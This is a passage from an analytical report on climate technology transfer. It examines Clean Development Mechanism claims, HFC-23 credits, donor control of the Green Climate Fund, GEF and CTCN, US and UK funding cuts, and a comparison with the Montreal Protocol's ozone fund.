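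Other differences between countries are too large to be an artefact. Developers claimed transfer in 83 per cent of Mexican projects, 80 per cent of Thai ones and 73 per cent of Vietnamese ones, even when the total includes projects whose documents do not mention transfer. In a companion paper based on the same 644 projects, Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière also found the highest rate in Mexico, at 68 per cent, followed by China at 59, Brazil at 40 and India at 12.

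In the 2010 study, transfer was more likely in countries with less technical capacity, presumably because a country that cannot make any of the equipment has to import it all. Thailand's 80 per cent may therefore partly reflect a lack of local technical capacity, so a high share is not necessarily a good sign for a country.

### Why a falling share can mean success or failure

Among Chinese projects whose documents addressed technology transfer, over 90 per cent of those that entered the system in 2004 and 2005 claimed to involve it, compared with only 14 per cent of those that entered in 2009 and 2010. The share also fell in India and Brazil, but it fell much less in most other countries.

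The secretariat reads this as a sign of success. It argues that early projects brought in foreign equipment and trained people, so later projects could rely on local suppliers. Its statistical model gives some support to this explanation. The more projects of one type a country already had, the less likely the next one was to claim transfer, as would be expected if the country had learned to make its own equipment. The coefficient is −0.006 per earlier project, so 100 earlier projects multiply the odds by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

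Transfer claims would also fall in a country that had learned nothing. Developers used "transfer" to mean technology that was new to the country, so the first wind farm with imported turbines qualified, but the fiftieth might not, even if all its turbines were still imported. This definition therefore explains some of the fall. The mix of projects also changed, from a few large industrial gas and landfill projects to many hydropower dams and wind farms, which had always claimed transfer less often.

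Even where local suppliers took over, the CDM may not have been the reason. Lema and Lema (2012) found that projects in China and India tended to use transfer channels that companies had opened before the CDM and independently of it. The secretariat partly concedes this, noting that similar technologies were reaching host countries by other routes. Chinese and Indian wind and solar firms grew impressively in these years, but for reasons that went well beyond carbon credits.

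To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know who made the equipment in later projects, who repaired it, and how the same industry developed in similar countries with few credits. The design documents show, at most, who made the equipment.

### How far to trust the claims

Developers wrote the claims, usually before building anything. For about a fifth of the projects that claimed transfer, the source country was unknown, often because the developer had not yet chosen a supplier. In 2010 the secretariat checked the coding by surveying developers from Seres's sample, and developers of 370 of the 3,296 projects replied. The replies confirmed 89 per cent of the claims of transfer and 88 per cent of the statements that there was none. Where the documents did not mention transfer, 58 per cent of the replies reported it. This suggests that the coders read the documents correctly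 and that the overall share of projects involving transfer was, if anything, too low. But the survey also relied on the developers' own accounts, and nobody visited the plants to check them.

Developers also had reasons to exaggerate technology transfer. Under China's rules, CDM projects "should promote" the transfer of environmentally sound technology, and India and South Korea had similar approval criteria. Claiming that a technology was new to the country could also help a developer argue that its project faced obstacles and was therefore additional. But 2,262 developers explicitly stated that their projects involved no transfer, so not all developers exaggerated.

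More seriously, even a true claim of transfer shows very little about learning. Of the projects that claimed transfer, 34 per cent expected to import only equipment, 14 per cent only knowledge, and 52 per cent both. "Knowledge" here means training and visits by foreign experts, so a foreign gas engine with a two-week course for its operators would count as both. That combination would bring the country to the first level of capability, *use*, and perhaps part of the way to *operate and repair*. The coding could not show whether anyone later adapted or produced the technology. As Schneider et al. (2008) pointed out, studies of this kind do not explain how a project's features lead to transfer.

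*Technology transfer under the Clean Development Mechanism* (2011) applies its own, stricter definition of transfer to the first 1,000 registered projects and concludes that the CDM's contribution "can at best be regarded as minimal". Other researchers reached more positive conclusions from much the same projects, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as transfer. The stricter definition is more useful for judging capability.

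Doubtful additionality weakens the claims further. According to Lema and Lema (2016), in *Low carbon innovation and technology transfer in latecomer countries*, some projects were cost-effective enough to go ahead without credits. Figures in the 2010 study make this plausible. The average wind project cost USD 661 for each tonne it would cut per year. Credit prices varied greatly, but at a round figure of USD 10 each, credits would bring in about 1.5 per cent of that investment annually. The return would be 2.7 per cent for hydropower, which cost USD 372 a tonne, and less than 0.2 per cent for solar, which cost USD 5,921. An extra 1.5 per cent a year could make a marginal wind farm profitable, but most wind farms are probably not that close to breaking even. For solar, credits at that price could hardly have changed any decision to invest.

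The projects were also concentrated in a few large countries. China had 40 per cent of the projects in 2010 and about 56 per cent of the expected emissions cuts. Together, China, India and Brazil accounted for 72 per cent of the projects and 77 per cent of the cuts. Outside the ten countries with the most projects, the remaining 71 host countries averaged about nine projects each, and many developing countries had none. One would expect this of a market, since buyers wanted many credits at low cost and large industrial economies with experienced developers could supply them. As a result, the CDM did least for the countries furthest behind in technical knowledge.

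### HFC-23: paying for cheap tonnes

The clearest case of credits rewarding something other than learning is the destruction of HFC-23, a waste gas from factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol's conversion factors, one tonne of HFC-23 counts as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A factory can burn the gas in a special incinerator.

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and, as waste, 300 tonnes of HFC-23, or 3 per cent of that amount. Each tonne of HFC-23 burned earns 11,700 credits, so burning all of it earns about 3.5 million, close to the average for HFC projects in the 2010 study. At USD 10 each, the credits bring in USD 35 million a year. If incineration costs 50 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, the factory spends less than USD 2 million and keeps the rest. If the refrigerant, its main product, sells for USD 1,500 a tonne,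 it brings in USD 15 million, less than half as much as the credits.

At that price, a factory has a reason to make more refrigerant, or to run its process less carefully, so that it has more waste to burn. The CDM tried to prevent this by limiting credits to existing factories and capping the share of waste that could count. In 2013 the European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market.

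The solar plant with its 70,000 credits would earn USD 0.7 million a year, a fiftieth of the factory's income. But building and running it could teach far more people skills they could use again, such as designing solar plants, maintaining inverters and keeping a weak grid stable. The factory's staff learn to run one incinerator, which has no use outside that kind of factory. A buyer who pays by the tonne has no reason to prefer the project that teaches more. Solar made up less than 1 per cent of projects in 2010, although many poorer countries would later want it more than any other technology.

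Destroying HFC-23 was worthwhile because the gas is very harmful and burning it is cheap. But in this example, a grant covering the factory's costs would have cut emissions by the same amount for about a twentieth of the money.

These projects also inflate the most favourable statistic about the CDM, that technology transfer accompanied 48 per cent of the expected emission cuts. In the 2010 study, the 86 HFC and nitrous oxide projects that claimed transfer were under 2 per cent of all projects but supplied more than a third of the cuts that came with transfer. Weighting by tonnes makes the average HFC project count for as much as 40 wind farms. The share of projects is a better guide to how widely technology spread, although it counts an incinerator the same as a wind farm.

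### The Paris Agreement's successor market

The CDM is now closing. Developers could request new credits until 30 June 2026, and the last transactions in its registry must be made by the end of that year. Its replacement, the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, keeps the same basic design, but its calculations are more conservative and the host country now has a climate pledge of its own. Emission cuts that the country sells abroad can no longer count towards that pledge, so its government has a reason not to sell the cheapest ones.

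The first credits under the new rules went to a project in Myanmar that distributes efficient cookstoves. UN Climate Change's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that the project received about 40 per cent fewer credits than the CDM's rules would have allowed. Some of the credits can go to South Korean companies, and Myanmar keeps the rest for its own pledge. More than 165 other projects are moving over from the CDM.

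Critics doubt that the correction is large enough. Pandey (2026), in *130 civil society groups urge UN to suspend first carbon credits*, reported that about 130 groups asked the new market's supervisors in October 2026 to suspend the Myanmar credits. The groups cited estimates that the project had received 14 times too many credits under the CDM and would still receive seven times too many under the new rules. They also worried that Myanmar's military authorities could profit. If the CDM estimate is even roughly right, a 40 per cent reduction is much too small, because it would leave the project with about eight times as many credits as it should have.

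Stricter accounting may make the count of tonnes more accurate, but the new market still pays by the tonne. A stove that a Myanmar workshop designed and can repair earns no more credits than an imported one that burns the same amount of wood.

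## Climate funds and the control that donors keep

A climate fund pays for emission cuts in advance with money from a few dozen governments, whereas a carbon market pays after the cuts happen with money from whoever wants the credits. The governments choose how much to give the fund and have a say in how it spends the money.

The convention's two main funds are the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which dates from the 1990s, and the Green Climate Fund (GCF), which became fully operational in 2015. By October 2025 the GCF had approved USD 19.3 billion for 336 projects in 134 countries, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), a briefing series on climate finance.

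### From a pledge to a project

Suppose the energy ministry of the imaginary solar country wants a second 50-megawatt plant, and this time wants its own engineers to help design it and to repair the inverters.

Each fund raises money through a *replenishment*, a round of pledges held every four years. Giving is voluntary, so any donor can refuse without justifying it. A GCF pledge becomes a formal commitment only when the donor signs a contribution agreement. In January 2026, two years into the current period, Canada, France and Italy had still not confirmed about USD 860 million of their pledges.

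Donors also use funding rounds to influence what the funds will do. For the GCF's 2020–2023 period, donors pledged before the Board had agreed on a strategic plan. They disliked this, so for the next period the Board had to finish its plan before the pledging conference. At the GEF, donors negotiate the fund's programme and policy reforms alongside their contributions.

The ministry must apply to either fund through an intermediary that the fund has approved. The GEF works through 18 agencies, mostly development banks and UN bodies. The GCF had accredited 158 organisations by October 2025, some of them *direct access entities*, which are national or regional institutions in developing countries. The GCF's Board can refuse to accredit an organisation whose financial controls or environmental safeguards it considers too weak. A large development bank already has such systems, while a small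 national agency may need years to build them. Accreditation does not guarantee funding. At the end of 2023, only 29 direct access entities had projects with the GCF.

An intermediary can also turn the ministry down, perhaps because the project is too small to cover the intermediary's costs or unlike anything it has managed before.

The country's government can veto a project. Its designated authority must tell the GCF that it has no objection to a project, and its GEF focal point must endorse a GEF project. But the government cannot use the veto to make an intermediary propose a project it wants.

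The GCF's staff and a panel of independent experts then assess the proposal's expected climate impact, the country's needs and value for money, and they can send back a weak proposal. The GEF allocates much of its money to countries by formula, so a ministry applying there may also have to wait for the next replenishment if its government has used up its share.

Next, the proposal goes to the fund's governing body. The GCF's Board has 24 members, half from developed and half from developing countries, and it normally decides by consensus. Since 2019 it has been able to vote when it cannot reach consensus, but a proposal needs four-fifths of the votes and fails if four members from either half vote against it. The GEF's Council has 32 members, 16 of them from developing countries. It also works by consensus, but its founding rules provide for a formal vote, in which a decision needs the support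 of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of donors that gave 60 per cent of contributions. A few large donors that together gave more than 40 per cent of the money can therefore block a decision that every other country supports.

Even after approval, the plant probably needs other lenders, and any of them can refuse on ordinary commercial grounds. The GCF's USD 19.3 billion went into projects worth USD 78.7 billion, so other sources supplied about three dollars for each dollar from the fund. Rich and poorer countries on the Board have long disagreed over whether the GCF should set a target for attracting outside money. A target would stretch the fund's resources further, but it would also favour projects that banks are already willing to finance.

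Co-finance probably works against the ministry's wish to involve its own engineers. A bank that lends for 20 years wants the plant to run from the first day, and the safest way to ensure that is to hire an experienced foreign contractor with a long service contract. Letting local engineers make design choices adds risk to the loan, while the benefits go to the country's next plant, which the bank may not finance. The form of the donors' contributions can have a similar effect. France and Canada provide some of their GCF money as loans or capital instead of grants. Money that a fund has to repay is better suited to a solar plant, which earns income, than to a school for technicians, which does not.

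Finally, the fund and the intermediary sign a legal agreement, and payments begin as the project meets its conditions. This takes time. In its work programme for 2026 to 2028, the GCF aims to approve USD 2.7 to 3 billion a year but to pay out only about USD 1.1 billion.

### What the evaluations found about technology

The GEF's Poznan strategic programme on technology transfer, named after the 2008 climate conference in Poland, started with about USD 50 million. It paid for technology needs assessments, pilot projects, partnerships with companies and four regional centres at development banks. The convention's Technology Executive Committee evaluated the programme in 2015. According to a summary by IISD (2015), two of the centres worked mainly with private firms and the other two mainly on public investment. Countries found the needs assessments useful, and some had drawn on them for their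 climate pledges.

The committee concluded that it was too early to judge the pilots and the company partnerships. The programme was seven years old, but most of its activities had begun only in the previous few years. The committee did draw some practical lessons, including the value of a regional presence, influential local champions and continuous funding for needs assessments. It also reported that the programme had led the GEF to publicise its technology work and talk to more people in the field. This benefited the GEF, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone in the recipient countries could do more than before.

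In a broader review, *Assessing climate change mitigation technology interventions by international institutions*, De Coninck and Puig (2015) listed the jobs that different groups must do for a technology to become established in a country. Researchers develop and adapt knowledge, firms experiment, banks lend, governments create markets, and users learn to operate the equipment. They then examined whether four international programmes had made these groups better at their jobs or connected them to one another. The four were the GEF-funded needs assessments, the Clean Development Mechanism, the World Bank's Climate Innovation Centres and the UN's National Cleaner Production Centres, which advise factories.

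All four programmes had promoted technology transfer, but they had given limited attention to the innovation capabilities of users, governments and universities, and none was aimed directly and exclusively at users. Of the five levels of capability, the programmes helped countries reach *use* and did much less to help them *adapt* or *invent*.

De Coninck and Puig also compared three earlier surveys covering hundreds of initiatives. Each survey found that initiatives usually concentrated on one part of the process, often the least risky. Few paid for demonstration projects. In one survey, three-quarters of the initiatives reported being involved in research, but the descriptions showed that many only helped others do it. Two of the surveys found too little work on adapting technologies to local conditions, which is the third level of capability.

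De Coninck and Puig acknowledge that these findings have limits. Their review covered many programmes in little detail, so some of the gaps it identified may not be real. Puig also worked at the UNEP DTU Partnership, which helped run the needs assessments. This would give him a reason to judge them kindly, but the review was fairly critical. The review is more than ten years old and predates nearly all GCF projects.

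Development banks have used the Clean Technology Fund since 2008 for renewable energy, efficiency and transport projects. Its mission includes transferring low-carbon technology, and it has received USD 9 billion and approved USD 6.9 billion for 192 projects, an average of USD 36 million each. *Evaluating the Climate Investment Fund's Clean Technology Fund* (2025) describes how the consultancy Itad evaluated it. The quantitative part of the evaluation measured emission cuts, money raised from others, installed capacity and energy savings. A plant can score well on all four even if foreign contractors always operate it. Only the case studies and interviews could have shown whether local engineers learned anything, and these cover a small part of the 192 projects.

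The GCF's Independent Evaluation Unit reviewed the fund's performance in 2019 and 2023 and will present a third review in early 2027. These reviews feed into the strategic plans, which set out what the Board wants the fund to achieve. According to Climate Funds Update, the plan for 2024–2027 has targets for low-emission infrastructure in up to 60 countries, for protecting up to 190 million hectares of ecosystems and for doubling the number of direct access entities with projects. The last target builds the capability to manage GCF money, but a national development bank can become very good at writing GCF proposals while foreign firms still build and repair everything it finances.

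SDG Action's *Is clean technology transfer an empty promise?* describes the initiatives outside the UN funds as mostly development projects and public-private partnerships that try to install more clean technology in countries with poor access to energy. These reach places that the carbon market neglected, but they do not always include sharing knowledge, and there are too few of them to meet the need.

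### The CTCN's finances

The effects of unsteady income on an institution are easier to see at the CTCN than at the funds, because it is smaller. It has no replenishment rounds and relies on voluntary contributions from a small number of governments. The third review for UNFCCC gives the following figures. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Year | Cash received (USD million) | Funds at year end (USD million) | Share not earmarked | Funds not earmarked (USD million) |
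|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.4 | 23.1 | 15% | 3.5 |
| 2021 | 12.1 | 24.5 | 16% | 3.9 |
| 2022 | 14.2 | 27.5 | 32% | 8.8 |
| 2023 | 9.4 | 20.4 | 47% | 9.6 |
| 2024 | 4.7 | 32.5 | 44% | 14.3 |
| 2025 | 9.8 | 21.3 | 51% | 10.8 |

The CTCN's income fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024 and then doubled. Its current programme of work, which runs from 2023 to 2027, was written in 2022, the best year in the table. If the planners had expected income to stay at its 2020–2022 average of about USD 12.9 million a year, they would have planned for USD 64.5 million over five years. They would have expected USD 38.7 million in the first three years, but the CTCN received USD 23.9 million. To reach the five-year total, it would have to raise more than USD 20 million in each of the last two years, which is more than it raised in any year in the table. The reviewers expect contributions to fall.

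Staffing is the hardest part to plan. If a team of regional specialists costs USD 1.5 million a year, it uses about a tenth of the income in a year like 2022 and almost a third in a year like 2024. A cautious manager therefore offers short contracts and leaves posts empty. The reviewers found high turnover, frequent understaffing and long periods under interim leaders, which fits this pattern.

The CTCN still completed 24 projects in 2024, one fewer than the year before, because it could draw on reserves. From the start of 2021 to the end of 2025, it took in about USD 50 million and its balance fell by about USD 2 million, so it must have spent about USD 10 million a year. At that rate, the USD 21.3 million it held at the end of 2025 would last two years. This seems to weaken the complaint that the CTCN has too little money.

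But the reserve is less secure than it looks. In 2024 the balance rose by USD 12 million although only USD 4.7 million came in, so the two columns cannot both count only cash. The balance probably includes contributions that donors had promised but not yet paid. The CTCN also had 116 projects in design or delivery in 2025. If each still needed USD 200,000, they would use up the whole balance.

About half of the balance is also earmarked, which means the donor has restricted it to a named purpose, region or project. If one donor's money is for hydrogen plans in three countries, the CTCN cannot use it to train inverter technicians in a fourth, even if the hydrogen work is late. The reviewers found that managing many separate contributions can delay projects.

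The share of the CTCN's money without such restrictions rose from 15 to 51 per cent in five years. This is an improvement, as the unrestricted balance roughly tripled in dollars. But part of the rise in the share came from a fall in earmarked money, from nearly USD 20 million to about USD 10 million, which left the CTCN with a somewhat smaller total.

Donors and recipients also want different things from the CTCN. A few funding agencies told the reviewers that its scope was still too broad, while some national offices found its new themes too top-down. Donors also want clearer evidence of results, but the CTCN partly blames a shortage of money for its lack of follow-up, which makes it hard for either side to act first. The simplest solution would be for a donor to earmark a small sum for follow-up, which would help everyone.

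### The United States and the United Kingdom

The biggest swings in climate funding have come from the United States. In 2014 it promised USD 3 billion to the new GCF. The Obama administration paid the first billion, the first Trump administration paid nothing, and the Biden administration paid a second billion in 2023 and pledged another USD 3 billion for 2024–2027. In early 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled the outstanding USD 4 billion, as the GCF confirmed to Devex (*Trump reneges on $4B in Green Climate Fund financing*). That was more than the GCF approved in all of 2025, a record year.

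For most of 2025, the United States kept its seat on the GCF's Board although it had withdrawn its money. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the government to leave the climate convention and dozens of other international bodies. Legal analysts at Just Security noted that the order defined withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding to" them, which left some doubt about whether a formal exit would follow. A day later, the Treasury gave up the GCF seat, effective immediately.

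The United States then formally withdrew from the convention on 27 February 2026, with effect from 27 February 2027, according to *United States of America* (2026), the official notice the United Nations issued as keeper of the treaty. In December 2026 it is therefore still a party, and the duty in Article 4.5 binds it on paper until the withdrawal takes effect. It left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026.

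Earlier American arrears had probably already reduced the GCF's approvals. In 2022 the fund ran short of money it could commit, and approvals fell to USD 1.42 billion from USD 2.9 billion the year before. The United States still owed USD 2 billion from its 2014 pledge, more than enough to cover the drop.

The United Kingdom, which had become the GCF's largest contributor after the American withdrawal, also cut its funding in May 2026. It told the fund that it would pay only £815 million of the £1.62 billion it had pledged for 2024–2027 (Gabbatiss, 2026, *UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor*). That is about 45 per cent less than it gave in the previous round. Mafalda Duarte, the GCF's executive director, told the Board that she expected a "material impact" on the fund's projects.

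This cut differed from the American one because the contributor had signed an agreement. Weeks later, the GCF Observer Network, a group of civil society and Indigenous organisations that follows the Board, objected that the contributor had gone back on it. The Network's *Intervention on Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026) called this unprecedented in the fund's history and pointed out that no GCF policy provides for it. If contributors can go back on signed agreements, the fund has to treat all its future income as uncertain.

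The GCF can now expect about USD 9.6 billion for 2024–2027, roughly 30 per cent less than the approximately USD 13.6 billion it could have expected before either cut. That is close to the totals for its two earlier funding periods, USD 9.3 billion and about USD 10 billion, but inflation has since reduced the value of the money.

The Green Climate Fund's approvals have not fallen yet. They exceeded USD 3 billion again this year, according to its *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year* (2026). But the fund approves projects against resources it already has, and in January it stressed that all its approved projects were fully funded (Green Climate Fund, 2026). The cuts will therefore affect the projects that countries are now preparing, including ones whose feasibility studies the CTCN may already have paid for.

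The next replenishment, for 2028–2031, is under way. In November the Green Climate Fund (2026) announced the first pledge, from Solomon Islands, a small developing country that is itself eligible for the fund's money.

### The donors' case

Donor governments spend taxpayers' money and have to explain to voters what it achieved. Mexico Business News' *Trump Withdraws US From Landmark Climate Treaty, 65 Other Bodies* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as complaining that the United States had "little to nothing to show for it". This goes too far for the GCF, which has hundreds of projects under way. But the funds have made the complaint harder to answer, because they measure megawatts and workshops and so cannot easily prove that they left a country more capable.

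Fraud is a risk when money passes through several organisations in countries with weak courts and auditors. In 2019 the magazine *Foreign Policy* reported allegations that money had been misappropriated from a GEF-funded energy efficiency project that the UN Development Programme managed in Russia. Accreditation, audits and payment in stages are sensible precautions, and the Russian case suggests that using a large UN agency is not enough by itself to prevent fraud.

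Donors also argue that many proposals are weak and that easier access would lead to bad projects being funded. There is some evidence for this. Climate Funds Update, which is generally sympathetic to recipients, doubts whether the GCF's latest reforms will raise the number of proposals from direct access entities or the quality of the GCF's projects. The CTCN's reviewers also heard that several national offices struggled to prepare good requests.

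These arguments support checks on how a fund spends its money, but not changes to the amount halfway through a funding period. According to Duarte, the United Kingdom cut its pledge while reducing its whole aid budget to spend more on security. Fraud and poor proposals were not the reason. In the US Treasury's *Treasury Announces the United States' Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to the GCF's goals, which in his view conflict with affordable and reliable energy. Better proposals from recipients would not have prevented either cut.

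Donors also reply that no democratic government can fully bind the next one, because every pledge depends on parliament's annual budget votes. This is true, but most of the GCF's donors have kept their pledges through changes of government, so it explains some donors' behaviour better than that of donors in general.

### The recipients' case

Poorer countries argue that the money fulfils a treaty obligation and that a debtor should not set the conditions of repayment. They also complain that when a donor withdraws money, a ministry that has spent two years preparing a proposal loses that work, while the donor loses almost nothing.

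Developed and developing countries have equal numbers on the GCF's Board, but this does not solve the problem because the Board does not decide how much money the fund receives. Developing countries can vote down a project or a policy but cannot vote for a larger replenishment. Some members of the CTCN's Advisory Board from developing countries also want more representation there, but extra votes would not have changed the income in the table above.

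One way to reduce this dependence is to fund institutions automatically. The Adaptation Fund, the smaller fund behind the CTCN's most successful programme, receives 2 per cent of Clean Development Mechanism credits. Selling these credits has raised USD 222 million, according to *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2026). No parliament can cancel this income, but it depends on the carbon price, and governments' pledges of USD 1.9 billion are far larger. The fund missed its yearly target of USD 300 million in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Its share will rise to 5 per cent under the Paris Agreement's new carbon market, so automatic income may become more important if that market grows.

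The recipients' case is weaker on what the money buys. Governments of poorer countries can refuse any GCF project in their territory and hold half the seats on the fund's Board. They have used this influence to press for more adaptation money and easier access for their own institutions. These are reasonable priorities, but the fund's main targets still do not include local engineers who can repair or redesign equipment. Recipient governments may care about this as little as donors do, because a minister may want to open a power station before the next election.

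### Control or size?

The climate funds are small, but their size alone does not explain why they have delivered little, so more money would not be enough to fix the problem. The GCF's planned payments of about USD 1.1 billion a year come to roughly USD 8 million for each of the 134 countries where it has projects. At its usual rate of co-finance, that supports about USD 34 million of investment per country each year. The imaginary solar plant might cost USD 40 million, so the average country could build less than one such plant a year, even if it spent nothing on flood defences, farming or transport.

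The funds' limited size explains well why they could not transform whole energy systems. It is a poor explanation for their neglect of learning, because learning is cheap compared with equipment. Test benches, spare parts and instructors' salaries for inverter repair might cost USD 2 million over several years, about 5 per cent of the price of the plant, so a fund that can afford the plant can also afford the training. Both small and large programmes have also measured their success by what they installed or produced, from the CTCN's workshops to the Clean Technology Fund's megawatts. If money were the main obstacle to learning, the larger programmes should have done noticeably better, but the evaluations do not suggest that they did.

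Donor control explains more, and short funding periods are probably a greater problem than votes, the usual focus of complaints. A repair school needs the same instructors for perhaps ten years before it has trained enough people to matter. Donors commit money for four years at a time, or for one year in the CTCN's case, and can change their minds between commitments. Even if nobody opposes learning, a manager who depends on this money will sensibly choose projects that finish quickly, such as a report, a course or a plant that a contractor hands over complete.

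This explanation is incomplete because recipient governments could have insisted on training in individual projects and often did not. It is also hard to test within the climate convention because all its institutions depend on voluntary contributions. A better test would be a fund with similar projects but steadier contributions and equal voting power for rich and poorer countries. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund comes close to that.

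## The ozone fund as a comparison

The Multilateral Fund pays poorer countries' agreed extra costs of giving up the industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Governments created it in 1990 to support the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out those chemicals. According to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, its grants total USD 4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, less than a quarter of what the Green Climate Fund had approved by late 2025. Yet countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, and designers of new funds often cite this one as the model. Comparing it with other funds also helps to show how much donor control explains their results.

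### How the treaty and the Fund work together

The treaty set binding deadlines for everyone but gave poorer countries a grace period. Rich countries had to phase out the most important chemicals by 1996. Countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years, and had until 2010 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, an evaluation for the World Bank, notes that the delay also gave them time to learn from the rich countries' conversions.

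The treaty restricted its members' trade in these chemicals with non-members, and threatened a ban on products made with them. Without those limits, a country could have stayed out of the treaty and expanded its production while its competitors paid to convert to substitutes.

Poorer countries still objected that the original treaty offered them little money or technology. China and India, both large producers, insisted that rich countries pay all the extra costs. In London in 1990, governments agreed to set up the Fund. China and India made their ratification conditional on raising its budget for the first three years from USD 160 million to USD 240 million.

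Every three years an expert panel estimates how much poorer countries will need from the ozone fund, and governments negotiate a total. Each rich country then owes a share based on the scale that the UN uses to divide its regular budget. ICF Consulting's *Evaluation of the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2004) found that 20 of 51 donors had arrears for 1991 to 2003, but that donors as a group had paid over 92 per cent of what they had agreed.

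An Executive Committee of seven members from each group of countries approves the spending. It works by consensus, but if it voted, a decision would need two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group, so neither side could impose a project or policy on the other. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a study of how the Fund developed, calls this equality "an almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between rich and poor countries. The Green Climate Fund has since adopted equal numbers too, so equal representation alone cannot explain why the ozone fund did better.

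The Fund also pays for a national ozone office in each country's government, and by the end of 2003 it had done so in 131 countries. The Committee added these offices to the original list of eligible costs. The offices collect the figures that countries must report each year on how much of every controlled chemical they produce and consume, and they deal with the factories. The CTCN's national offices have a comparable job, but most lack the money to do it.

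### What a refrigerator factory receives

The Fund's central idea is *incremental cost*, the difference between what a firm spends when it converts and what it would have spent otherwise.

The factory makes 100,000 refrigerators a year. It uses one CFC as the coolant and another to blow the insulating foam. Each refrigerator takes 0.6 kilograms of CFCs in total, so the factory uses 60 tonnes a year. It decides to switch to a coolant that does not harm ozone and to blow the foam with cyclopentane, which is cheap but flammable.

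| Cost of the project | USD | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|
| New foaming machines, ventilation and gas alarms | 700,000 | Yes |
| New equipment for filling and leak-testing | 200,000 | Yes |
| Redesign, trials and staff training | 100,000 | Yes |
| Dearer coolant and compressors for one year, at USD 1 per refrigerator | 100,000 | Yes |
| Enlarging the line to make 150,000 refrigerators | 400,000 | No |

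The eligible costs come to USD 1.1 million. The larger line is useful to the owners, but the treaty does not require it, so they pay for it themselves. If a company from a rich country owns a fifth of the factory, the Fund covers only the local owners' share, which is USD 880,000. The Committee also sets a ceiling for each industry on the cost per kilogram of chemical removed. At USD 14 per kilogram, the ceiling for 60,000 kilograms is USD 840,000, so the Fund grants that amount and the local owners pay the remaining USD 40,000.

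If the new coolant and compressors come to cost USD 1 less per refrigerator than the old ones, the eligible costs fall to USD 900,000 and the grant to USD 720,000. The method aims to leave the firm neither better nor worse off. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, by contrast, a factory that burned HFC-23 could earn many times what the burning cost.

The incremental cost calculation does not account for whether the firm would have converted anyway. A factory that exports to countries where CFC refrigerators are illegal might have switched without a grant, but its calculated incremental cost is the same as that of a factory that needed one.

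The calculation also doesn't count learning for its own sake. This factory's engineers learn to adapt their refrigerators to a new coolant and to work safely with a flammable gas, but the factory stays at the level of *produce*, where it was before the project.

### Tonnes, money and skills

Evaluators could measure the Fund's results much better than anyone has measured those of the climate funds, because the treaty covers specific chemicals and governments report on them every year. ICF International's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012), by the same consultancy under a later name, found that projects had ended the use of 256,153 tonnes of these chemicals and the production of 192,628 tonnes between 1993 and 2011, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. All the poorer countries that reported their 2010 consumption had met the CFC deadline.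 Projects took 31 months on average instead of the planned 20, but they removed slightly more than promised, at slightly lower cost.

These figures have limits. ICF worked from the Fund's own project database and interviews with 25 governments, and it listed limited access to field data as a problem. Atmospheric measurements have also exposed gaps in official reporting. MOPAN, a network of donor governments that assesses international organisations, noted evidence of large, unexplained emissions of a banned CFC. In November 2026 governments were still discussing why reported HFC-23 emissions do not match what scientists observe in the air.

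Estimates of value for money vary even more. IGSD (2023), an advocacy institute, calculates that the Fund has cut greenhouse gases for USD 0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. At that price, USD 4.5 billion would have paid for cuts of about 64 billion tonnes. ICF's estimate for projects up to 2011 was 6.7 billion tonnes, counting 15 years of emissions. The two estimates cover different periods, but the tenfold gap suggests that IGSD credits the Fund with much of what the treaty as a whole achieved.

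Far less is known about the projects' lasting effects on firms. When the Fund was about twenty years old, ICF found that nobody systematically recorded which technologies projects chose, and recommended that governments consider tracking technology transfer. The closest evidence is *The Montreal Protocol's multilateral fund and sustainable development*, which reviews 50 of the 931 projects that the UN Industrial Development Organization carried out over 13 years. Some firms became more competitive at home and abroad, and a few created jobs. A smaller number had trouble at first with quality and productivity, or cut jobs as they reorganised their production. One would expect these results when working factories get new equipment, and they do not show whether the engineers could manage the next conversion alone.

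The Fund also served some firms much better than others. In its first decade it concentrated on large factories, where one grant could remove many tonnes of chemicals. Kelly finds it regrettable that the Fund had no fair plan for small firms from the start. By 2004 the remaining chemicals were in many scattered workshops, which are harder to find and cost more per tonne to convert.

### Cheaper substitutes or the Fund?

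A sceptic can argue that all this would have happened anyway because chemical companies already had substitutes for CFCs. On this view, the treaty only formalised what the companies planned to do, and the Fund paid poorer countries to buy what would soon have been the normal product.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the first part of this argument. She counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 molecules experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs, and compared the counts with those for other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent relative to the comparison group. A second method, which uses a weighted mix of chemicals as a closer match for the substitutes,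 gave increases of 135 and 180 per cent. Both methods show a large effect, but its size is uncertain.

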